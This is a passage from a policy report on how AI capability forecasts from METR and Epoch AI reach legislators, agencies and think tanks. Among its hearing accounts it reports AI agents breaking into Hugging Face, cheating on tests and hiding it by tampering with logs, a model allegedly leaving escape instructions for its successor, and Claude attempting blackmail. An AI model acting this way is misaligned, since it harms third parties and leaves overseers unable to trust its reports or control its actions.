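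### The critics and METR's replies

Much of the criticism starts from METR's own statements. When METR released the first chart in March 2025, it warned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear what the trend meant for the real world. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, answered misinterpretations of the measure in a post in METR's *Notes*.

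One objection is that the tasks come almost entirely from software work. METR agrees, and in follow-up research it found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A labor ministry therefore can't apply the two-hour or 12-hour figure to accountants or nurses, though it has some reason to expect AI to improve steadily at parts of their work too.

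Small samples are a problem mainly for long tasks, because METR has few of them and has timed people on even fewer. METR replies that errors shift the estimates for all the models together and leave the slope mostly unchanged. That is convincing for the trend since 2019, but less so for the trend since 2024, which covers few models and changed noticeably when METR changed its tasks.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. They recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so a jump from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours,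 although both are tenfold.

This weakens some popular comparisons. The rise in the Safety Report from under ten minutes to half an hour lies largely within the flat stretch and may reflect a smaller gain in ability than it seems to. The doubling times since 2023 and 2024 are also based partly on models that were crossing that stretch, which would make progress look faster. But the flat stretch can't explain all of the acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was already past it, with a horizon of about 60 minutes on the revised tasks, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling about every three months.

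The hardest criticism to answer is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. METR's own evidence supports it. SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, checks code changes with automatic tests, but the people who maintain the software would not have accepted roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed. Kwa and colleagues also scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. METR can reply that performance on the messier tasks improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. But those tasks were also scored automatically, so this comparison can't show what happens when people judge the result.

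METR included such tasks in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, the skeptic who helped write the Safety Report, welcomed the move to more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data has superseded the benchmark. He calculates from records that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The estimated METR-style horizons he compares these with are 33 and 41 times as long.

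The 33-fold gap implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours, which METR hadn't measured. Naam estimated it from Epoch's capabilities index, using a rule of thumb that relates the index to METR's horizons. METR's best published 80% figure before November was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though it was for an older model than those OpenAI was using in October. A 12-fold gap is within the range that METR found between contractors and maintainers, and OpenAI's researchers know their own code well, so much of the difference may come from whose time each organization counts. Naam acknowledges that this could explain a gap of up to tenfold, but he is probably right that it doesn't explain everything.

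His stronger point is his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. OpenAI's headline figures allow a rough check. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

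These estimates are crude, since each curve rests on two data points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of tasks they describe. Still, they agree with Naam's 16 minutes and may explain why he and METR's admirers see such different trends. An agency that can check every result and discard the failures could reasonably plan around the 50% line. An agency that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs at least the 80% line, which had hardly moved in seven months on OpenAI's real tasks.

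## What do legislators and public consultations hear from AI trend researchers?

Hammond, who was not part of METR, described its trend to Congress. A year later, in September 2026, METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside the head of the AI Futures Project. Forecasting groups can also write to officials, because governments often ask the public for comments while drafting a policy.

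### How evidence reaches a committee

In the US Congress, committee chairs largely decide what hearings cover and can compel people to testify or hand over documents, according to the National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. Chairs belong to the majority party, but the minority usually gets to pick at least one witness. The official record of Hammond's House hearing, for example, lists Nicol Turner Lee, a technology-policy researcher, as "Minority Witness".

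Members of Congress whose party doesn't hold the committee chair often have to write letters instead of requiring testimony. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but they needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to allow it. They sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

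A witness submits written testimony and then summarizes it aloud in about five minutes. The committee publishes the written text, so the public record can include all of a forecast's conditions even if the members in the room don't hear them.

Some researchers brief legislators in private. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a one-hour closed briefing on September 16, 2026, for senators from both parties, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). The speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. A closed briefing has no public transcript, so outsiders can't check which figures the senators heard or how the speakers qualified them.

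### METR and the AI Futures Project before the Senate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. On September 30, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on the dangers of such agents. Five witnesses testified, including Chris Painter of METR and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation.

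Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports what Painter told the senators about METR's findings from its investigation of the break-in. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days hiding it, partly by interfering with logs.

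*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) was a reconstruction of events with no forecast, which seems to have been deliberate. In his written statement, Painter stressed that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems".

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he also said agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days. The statement is defensible, since agents had completed weeks-long tasks on MirrorCode, but METR's best published figure at an 80% success rate was about three hours. His statement again left out how often the agents fail.

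Kokotajlo gave the senators a forecast. In the text of his five-minute talk, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he says that nobody knows when AI companies will automate the whole process of AI research, but that he "personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028". This is clearly one person's judgment, but he did not mention that other forecasters expect slower progress. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI at 2050. The two dates don't directly contradict each other, because the panel was forecasting a broader achievement than automated research and the institute itself thinks its panel underestimates progress. But they differ enough that a senator planning legislation would want to hear both.

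He asked for much more transparency, because OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it only six days on its premises. He also asked the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited "recent estimates", without naming who made them, that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their compute for AI research and development. Cutting that share to 10%, the example he gave, would leave their researchers with about a fifth of the compute they have now.

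Kokotajlo also suggested using trend data to check whether companies keep their word. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". If they meant it, he said, the trendlines of progress toward automated research at their companies would bend downwards.

Current measurements may be too imprecise to show quickly that a company has slowed down. Suppose a company's time horizon had been doubling every four months and began doubling every eight. After a year it would have grown 2.8 times instead of eight times, so it would be below the old trend by a factor of 2.8. METR's uncertainty range for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes, a factor of about four. Results from several models would narrow the range, but a company could still progress at half its former pace for many months before outsiders were sure of it.

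In the exchanges Liu describes, the senators did not discuss the date or the trendlines. Kokotajlo's warning about AI systems building their successors led to an argument about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents run loose. Hawley repeatedly raised liability and wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause.

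Painter had more success with his request that companies and the government publish more about AI capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Several senators supported more public reporting of incidents, Krishnan writes, although the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Their support is understandable, since senators can respond to a break-in that has already happened without deciding whether to believe a forecast.

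Kokotajlo testified again on October 5, by video link, to the New York City Council, which was considering bills on whistleblowers and a city-run "kill switch" for AI. He called for more transparency and slower development of the most advanced models, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked executives from the AI companies to quantify the risk in the worst case, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. "I don't know," said Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, adding that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin was asking for an elicited forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's specialty, from people with a strong interest in the answer.

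### Trend figures from other witnesses

Members of Congress had asked about automated AI research more than a year before Kokotajlo testified. In June 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The hearing was about competition with China, but members spent much of it on loss of control over AI, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*. The witnesses included Jack Clark of Anthropic and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

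Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collected the members' questions. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the risks of automating AI research. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. When Clark suggested that safety testing might reduce such risks, Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require AGI to align with human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

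Dunn's evidence came from Anthropic's own papers. Members often rely on company research when they discuss dangerous behavior, since the companies have the models and run many of the experiments. Some trend data also comes from the companies. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, testified beside Painter and Kokotajlo in September 2026. His account of the hearing, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), relies on two figures from Anthropic. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. By September, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

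Both figures are useful and would have been hard for outsiders to produce. The speedup figure implies a doubling about every 2.7 months, faster than any of METR's published rates, but it comes from one task. The 26% figure relies on Anthropic's own models to judge how much of the work Claude had led. A senator who hears these figures alongside METR's should know that Anthropic sells the model it was measuring.

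The House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI in April 2026, and Beall was on the panel again. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, answered that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, according to AP. Atkinson did want the government to fund safety research seriously. His answer to Crane was an opinion that members could only accept or reject, whereas a published forecast includes a question and a date, so somebody can check it later.

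At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on the economy on June 11, 2026, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, testified about how the evidence on AI's effects on individual tasks compares with the evidence on firms and the whole economy. His testimony, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), begins with large gains on single tasks. Customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, and the least experienced resolved about 34% more. In three experiments at large companies, programmers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

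The gains are smaller or absent elsewhere. When researchers tested people on a managerial task chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, those who used AI were 19% less likely to get the right answer. Rinehart finds the effects on whole firms "more muted" than those on tasks, which he explains partly with the history of electricity. American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until about 1920, and the largest gains came only after firms had redesigned their factories around it.

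Rinehart cites a METR trial as an example of AI's limits for skilled workers. In the trial, AI slowed 16 experienced programmers by 19% across 246 tasks. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that AI would cut completion time by almost 40%, and the programmers believed afterward that it had cut it by 20%.

Rinehart rightly calls the study limited. It was also old by the time of the hearing, because it tested tools from early 2025 and the best models' 50% time horizon had grown about 12-fold within a year. When he describes the study, he names its four researchers but doesn't mention METR. A senator who knew METR from Hammond's testimony as the source of the fast trend might not have realized that the same group had found that AI slowed people down.

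Rinehart treats the gap between tasks and the economy as what Congress most needs to understand, and he recommends scenario planning and better data. Another witness, Sarah Myers West, warned that the AI industry poses risks to the economy whether or not there is an AI bubble, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

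### METR's comment on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration issued a request for information asking the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. US agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they write a binding rule, but a request for information creates no such duty. Officials can adopt or ignore suggestions without explaining why.

METR replied on March 15, 2025, shortly before it published its first task-length chart. In METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), the group asked the government to:

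1. work with the leading AI developers to improve their security and internal controls;
2. have NIST, the federal standards agency, lead the writing of standards for how and when developers test for dangerous abilities, including automated AI research;
3. prepare measures it might later need, such as mandatory reporting of large training runs and outside oversight of safety plans;
4. measure how far AI companies and other critical industries have automated their research and development.

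For the fourth item, METR proposed asking companies for the ratio of their research spending on compute to spending on labor, and cited an Epoch AI article in support. It also suggested new questions for existing Census Bureau and National Science Foundation surveys. Companies still keep much of this information private. Eighteen months later, Kokotajlo had to rely on outside estimates when he told senators how much compute goes to AI research.

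METR used its own unpublished trend to argue that the matter was urgent. It wrote that the length of task AI systems could do had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. It said that extending the trend would imply that AI could handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts" within five years. METR described task length as measured "at a given level of reliability" but did not say that the level was 50%. Hammond and the front page of the International AI Safety Report later omitted the 50% level too.

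METR can partly defend comparing AI with human experts, because the professionals it timed on its longer tasks also failed about half the time. But an official reading the comment knew neither success rate and would probably have pictured an AI that reliably does a month of expert work.

As part of its third request, METR suggested basing the reporting of large training runs on an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. But two months before the Action Plan came out, the administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

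METR's other requests are harder to trace, even where a policy resembles them. METR's comment allowed the government to reuse its contents "without attribution". The wording seems to be standard, because the same sentence appears in a footnote to Rinehart's Senate testimony, where it makes no sense. Under such terms, readers couldn't tell from a matching idea in a government document who had supplied it, and several people may have submitted the same idea.

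The European Commission left a clearer record when it consulted on its guidelines for general-purpose AI models in 2025. The compute figure for general-purpose models increased tenfold between the public draft and the final text. The reason the Commission gave concerned its own choice of example models, so it doesn't show whose comments, if anyone's, persuaded the Commission.

### How lawmakers responded in autumn 2026

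Lawmakers reacted mainly to incidents. In September the research lab Transluce reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI confirmed this and said its agents had also interfered with the sites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wanted the House to return early from its election recess and pass bills such as his Stop Rogue AI Act, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*.

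On November 18, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the head of the White House's AI task force that AI's ability to find weaknesses in software was improving faster than the country's defenses. Although this is a claim about a trend, they supported it with recent cases, such as the flaws AI had found in the programming language PHP, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). They asked for defensive AI tools and security standards for agents.

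House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its members plan to help write AI bills and to assess the causes of serious AI failures for Congress. Moran, one of its three leaders, had asked about automated AI research in June 2025. He is the clearest example of a member whose interest in the subject lasted beyond one hearing, though no public evidence connects his interest to a forecasting group.

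### Plans for the new Congress

The Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and will take over the committees on January 3, 2027. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship, and other people will decide whether to invite METR or the AI Futures Project again.

Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, will probably chair the full Homeland Security Committee, whose subcommittee heard Painter and Kokotajlo. She has advertised for a policy adviser on AI security and safety, the National Law Review reports. She also plans AI hearings, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). She plans them because of a test she asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to run. Within 12 hours, four popular chatbots had each given the testers information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the auditors had used an older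 version of ChatGPT. Such tests go out of date quickly, so an auditor would have to repeat them to show Congress whether the problem is getting better or worse.

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who wants to chair the House Science Committee, has said she will focus on "responsible regulations for AI". Chip exports may get more of Congress's attention at first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects promises, the latest of which are mostly about Nvidia, its sales to China and President Trump's part in the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

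Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. METR asked for something similar in March 2025. The resemblance is weak evidence that METR influenced the bill, because by late 2026 Anthropic was publishing its own figures on the subject and Kokotajlo had raised it with the Senate. If the requirements became law, they would create a lasting demand for trend data, and companies would have to disclose information that outsiders currently estimate.

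The Democrats have not settled who would lead this work in the House. Hakeem Jeffries, their choice for speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Without a panel, researchers will have to explain AI trends to several committee chairs, each with a different interest in AI.

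## Who carries the figures from researchers to officials?

The senators who heard Painter and Kokotajlo were unusual in getting their figures from the people who had produced them. Most officials learn of a forecasting group's work through an intermediary, such as a statistical website, a think tank, a legislative research service or a newspaper. Intermediaries make the figures easier to find and understand, but they often drop the error range, the date or the definition.

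### Statistical publishers

Epoch AI publishes its database of more than 3,200 AI systems under an open license, so anyone can reuse it for free. Our World in Data, an Oxford-based website that tracks long-run trends in health, poverty and technology, used it to make the chart *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*. The website also explains what increases a model's compute, such as larger datasets and more complex designs, which a ministry economist would struggle to learn from Epoch's spreadsheet.

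Our World in Data describes the values as estimates with "some uncertainty", a phrase that covers both the models whose compute Epoch knows closely and those for which it is guessing. The dates are also confusing, because the page credits "Epoch AI (2026)" but gives the last update as March 12, 2025, and the next as December 2026. If the chart stops in March 2025 and compute grows four to five times a year, an official who used it 18 months later would miss models with eight to 11 times the compute of the largest ones shown.

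The other big statistical publisher is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), whose AI Index is a yearly collection of data on AI research, investment and policy. The Index's main advantages are its breadth and predictable schedule. The European Commission hosts the full text of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) on its website for adult educators.

### Think tanks

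Think tanks work out what a figure means for a particular law. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. An office planning its hiring can use that more easily than a growth rate. But Kumar and Manning restate Epoch's growth rate of four to five times a year as growth in "mean model size", although Epoch was describing notable and frontier models, which may grow faster than the average model.

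The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, told EU policymakers that AI companies were increasing "their compute budgets by more than fourfold annually". Readers could take "budgets" to mean money, but spending has grown more slowly. In the evidence annex to its Compute Roadmap, the UK's technology ministry (DSIT, 2025) uses Epoch's estimate that the cost of training has grown 2.6-fold a year since 2016. Over five years, fourfold annual growth compounds to about 1,000-fold, while 2.6-fold growth compounds to about 120-fold.

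Think tanks also have access to officials. Hammond could present METR's figures to a House subcommittee because his think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, works on technology policy in Washington, where committees look for witnesses.

### Research services, companies and the press

The Congressional Research Service writes briefs for members of Congress and their staff. It can be more careful than the forecasting groups' other readers. Its *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* warns that many developers don't report training compute and that there is no standard way to measure it.

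A later brief by the Congressional Research Service (2025) links to an Epoch AI newsletter article about the computing needs of different model designs, in a list with Reuters, OpenAI and a technology blog. A busy staffer can't tell from the list what kind of source the article is. Epoch AI describes the newsletter as commentary by individual authors, including some "speculative forays", so it deserves less weight than Epoch's databases.

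AI companies can report things that outsiders cannot measure, such as Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads. Officials who repeat company claims often omit the baseline for comparison. DSIT repeated a claim from an OpenAI product announcement that the cost per token of GPT-4o mini had fallen 99% "compared to earlier models", without naming those models.

Newspapers quickly reach officials who will never open a technical paper. In 2026 The Indian Express reprinted a New York Times article on METR's chart. The reporter explained that the chart covers only programming and AI research and quoted a critic who thinks it is close to useless, which is more context than Hammond gave Congress. But he also wrote that agents could complete the tasks "reliably", which is as misleading as it was on the front page of the International AI Safety Report. He asked METR's researchers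 how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, would start that year. Their answers ranged from under 1% to about 10%. These are personal guesses, but a briefing note could easily present them as METR's findings.

### One growth rate, from study to government page

The growth rate of training compute shows how much a figure can change on its way from researchers to officials. In 2022 Sevilla, Heim, Ho and three colleagues published a study of 123 machine-learning models, which Epoch AI presents in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*. Heim (2023) summarized the study under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The result then appeared in *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit.

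Epoch updated the study in 2024. Stanford HAI gave its own version of the trend in the 2025 AI Index and repeated it in a digest for policymakers (Stanford HAI, 2025). DSIT published another version that July. The last column of the table converts each wording into growth per year.

| Source | Wording | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 study | "a doubling time closer to 6 months" | 4 times |
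| Heim, 2023 | "a factor of 55 million over the last 12 years" | 4.4 times |
| UK government, 2023 | "over the past decade by a factor of 55 million" | 5.9 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 update | "4-5x/year" | 4 to 5 times |
| Stanford HAI, full report, 2025 | "New research finds", then "doubles approximately every five months" | 5.3 times |
| Stanford HAI, digest, 2025 | "is doubling approximately every five months" | 5.3 times |
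| DSIT, 2025 | "seven times faster than Moore's Law" | 11.5 times |

In 2023, British officials kept the factor of 55 million but shortened the period from 12 years to a decade. Since 55 million is about 25.7 doublings, this cut the implied doubling time from 5.6 months to 4.7. Over five years, the first rate gives growth of about 1,700 times and the second about 7,400 times.

The officials cited the 2022 study, so they may never have seen Heim's summary. They could have caught the mistake from their next footnote, where they wrote that spending on compute was growing by about 200% a year and the cost of compute was falling by about 30% a year. Tripled spending at 70% of the price buys about 4.3 times as much compute, which matches Heim's version. The mistaken sentence was still on the government's website after an update in April 2025.

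Stanford HAI's changes are smaller. Its doubling time of five months is slightly shorter than Epoch's range of about 5.2 to six months. The full report attributes the figure to "new research" without naming the source there, though it is almost certainly Epoch. The digest omits that attribution, so a policymaker who reads only the digest sees an estimate stated as fact. The Commission posted the full report, including the figure, on its website, though hosting a report isn't the same as quoting it.

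DSIT's version instead comes from a 2019 MIT Technology Review article, cited in its footnote, about an OpenAI analysis. The analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law means a doubling about every 24 months, hence "seven times faster". Epoch had already corrected this in 2022, using about ten times as much data, and its figures put the ratio between four and five. DSIT's 2025 statement that compute "has been rising" at the older rate obscures the fact that the data ended in 2018.

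### Three sources, one dataset

Suppose a ministry finds the same growth rate in the AI Index, on Our World in Data and in a think tank's brief. If each had measured it separately, with a one-in-ten chance of a serious error, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand. If all three took it from Epoch, the chance is still one in ten, because their agreement shows only that they copied the figure correctly.

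Research and policy organizations commonly draw on Epoch AI's work. Our World in Data names Epoch as a source. Epoch quotes Rishi Bommasani of Stanford HAI as saying that his colleagues at the AI Index use its material "extensively", and the Index has also commissioned analyses from Epoch. Markus Anderljung of GovAI listed Epoch among the organizations he cites most, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said it was probably the one he cites most.

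Figures from the same source can also appear to conflict. In 2023 the UK government wrote that the data used to train AI was growing "at over 50% per year". Two years later, DSIT put the growth at 3.7 times a year since 2010. An Our World in Data article on the scaling of AI gives a doubling time of nine to ten months, or growth of about 2.3 to 2.5 times a year. All three figures come from Epoch's researchers or data, but from different years and different sets of models. An official might wrongly think that three teams had reached different results.

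DSIT's annex is a good test case because its footnotes are unusually complete. Seven footnotes support the figures in its paragraph on what drives demand for compute. Five lead to Epoch's website. The other two lead to OpenAI, which sells AI, and one of those goes through MIT Technology Review.

DSIT commissioned the projections of UK demand from the consulting firm McKinsey, which also lists Epoch among several sources in at least eight footnotes to that work. Some of these footnotes also list *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that itself uses Epoch's estimates. Another footnote gives only the web address of a paper on the cost of training, written by Epoch researchers and members of the AI Index team.

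Because McKinsey's analysis is internal, outsiders can't tell how much the projections depend on Epoch. DSIT says the projections are uncertain and don't represent a final government view. The UK government left out this caution when it wrote in the press release for the Compute Roadmap that demand is "already expected to surge by 5.7x" by 2035. That sentence gives no range and doesn't name McKinsey.

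The annex has independent evidence on other subjects. The share of British businesses using AI comes from the Office for National Statistics, and McKinsey also used data on chip shipments. The annex depends most on Epoch for the worldwide trends at the start of the document, which are the reason for planning more compute.

Even the first figure in the executive summary comes from Epoch, although only a later footnote shows this. DSIT writes that developers released 165 models above 100,000 exaFLOP (10^23 FLOP) in 2024, up from 30 in 2022. But by July 2025, Epoch had counted only 201 confirmed models and 126 possible ones across all years. If DSIT's figures included only confirmed models, just six would remain for all other years combined, including 2023 and the first half of 2025. DSIT's count therefore probably includes models whose size Epoch could not confirm.

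### People as a channel

Researchers also bring their figures to officials themselves. Five of the six people who wrote the 2022 compute study have since contributed to official evidence. Heim and Sevilla advised the European Commission on its compute threshold, Ho and Besiroglu helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Hobbhahn testified to the Senate. Heim worked for both GovAI and Epoch when he summarized the study in 2023, so a GovAI paper that cited Epoch at the time might have been citing a colleague's work.

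Ajeya Cotra was on Epoch's board in January 2026. Later that year The Indian Express described her as a recent recruit to METR, and by September she was briefing senators privately as an independent researcher. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR's work began, and reviewed the UK's 2023 discussion paper. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed CAISI.

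This gives officials access to results before publication. In the 2023 paper, British officials cited a "forthcoming analysis by Epoch" on the efficiency of language-model algorithms. They also cited unpublished work on improving models after training, whose authors included Pablo Villalobos of Epoch and Tom Davidson, who later joined Epoch's board. Somebody must have told the officials about these findings, which readers of the paper couldn't yet check.

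Fellowships place people inside government more systematically. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit, runs the best-known program in this field. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks such as RAND. Applicants don't need policy experience. *2026 Horizon Fellowship* describes separate tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. An office without an AI specialist gains someone who can explain the difference between a 50% and an 80% time horizon, and who will probably know which groups to call.

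### Is this undue influence?

Critics object mainly to Horizon's funding. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, which was also an early backer of OpenAI and gets much of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A managing director at the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, told Epoch that he often uses estimates from Epoch's reports when planning AI grants. The same foundation has therefore helped to put staff in government and relied on Epoch data that those staff are likely to use.

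The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connects Horizon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose members often fear an AI catastrophe. It reports that fellows have sometimes worked on policies the movement cares about, such as limits on chip exports to China. Other critics worry that such fellows steer Congress toward long-term dangers and away from regulating the harms AI companies cause today.

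This is evidence of access and shared views, but much weaker evidence that fellows changed decisions, since many politicians in both parties support chip controls for their own reasons. Outside funding for congressional fellows is also not new; American scientific societies began it in the 1970s. Host offices can turn down a fellow or ignore the advice. The Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order and moved to rescind the export rule on model weights, which would be surprising if this network controlled policy.

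In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the charity adviser Founders Pledge recommends the program to donors partly because every fellow who had finished it stayed in policy or public service. Supporters can take this as proof that the fellows want public careers rather than a brief chance to lobby, while critics could answer that it prolongs the funder's influence. These career paths don't show what the fellows did in office, and no public record compares the offices that had them with similar ones that did not.

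I think the concern is more justified for evidence than for votes. If a fellow recommends a GovAI paper that uses Epoch's data, and an outside adviser from Epoch confirms the figure, the office may believe it has checked the figure twice when both checks rely on Epoch. Skeptics on review panels can reduce this risk, and the panel for the UK's 2023 paper included one, Arvind Narayanan, as well as Christiano. But the government listed its reviewers by name only, so the list didn't show that Christiano came from the organization that had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, work that the paper cites.

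## How do projections of AI computing power and electricity enter national plans?

Governments that plan for AI need to know how much electricity data centers will use. They get most of their forecasts from national laboratories, consultants and market analysts. AI forecasting groups estimate how large the biggest training sites will become and supply growth rates that others use in longer projections. Forecasts for the same year can differ several-fold depending on whether they count equipment or extend a trend.

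### Counting the chips

The equipment method multiplies four numbers:

site power = chips × power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, and Epoch AI, gives figures for the power demand of a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip is rated at 700 watts. The rest of the server roughly doubles that, and the building's cooling and other loads add 10–30%. The total is 1,540 to 1,820 watts per chip, or 154 to 182 megawatts (MW) for the site.

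Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is a real site of this size. With 100,000 H100s, it had a peak capacity of about 150 MW. After xAI doubled it to 200,000 chips, EPRI expected it to draw 300 MW from the grid by fall 2025. Both figures work out to 1,500 watts per chip, so the calculation is between 3% and 21% too high. Multiplying the original 100,000 chips by their rated power alone gives 70 MW, less than half of the site's peak capacity at the time.

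DSIT, the UK technology ministry, wrote that one gigawatt (GW) of computing capacity can run about a million high-end chips. In a footnote, it assumes that each chip uses 1,000 watts and that all the power goes to the chips. DSIT measures capacity as the load of the computing equipment, so it can fairly leave out the building's cooling, but it should have counted the power used by the rest of each server. With that included, a gigawatt runs about 500,000 chips.

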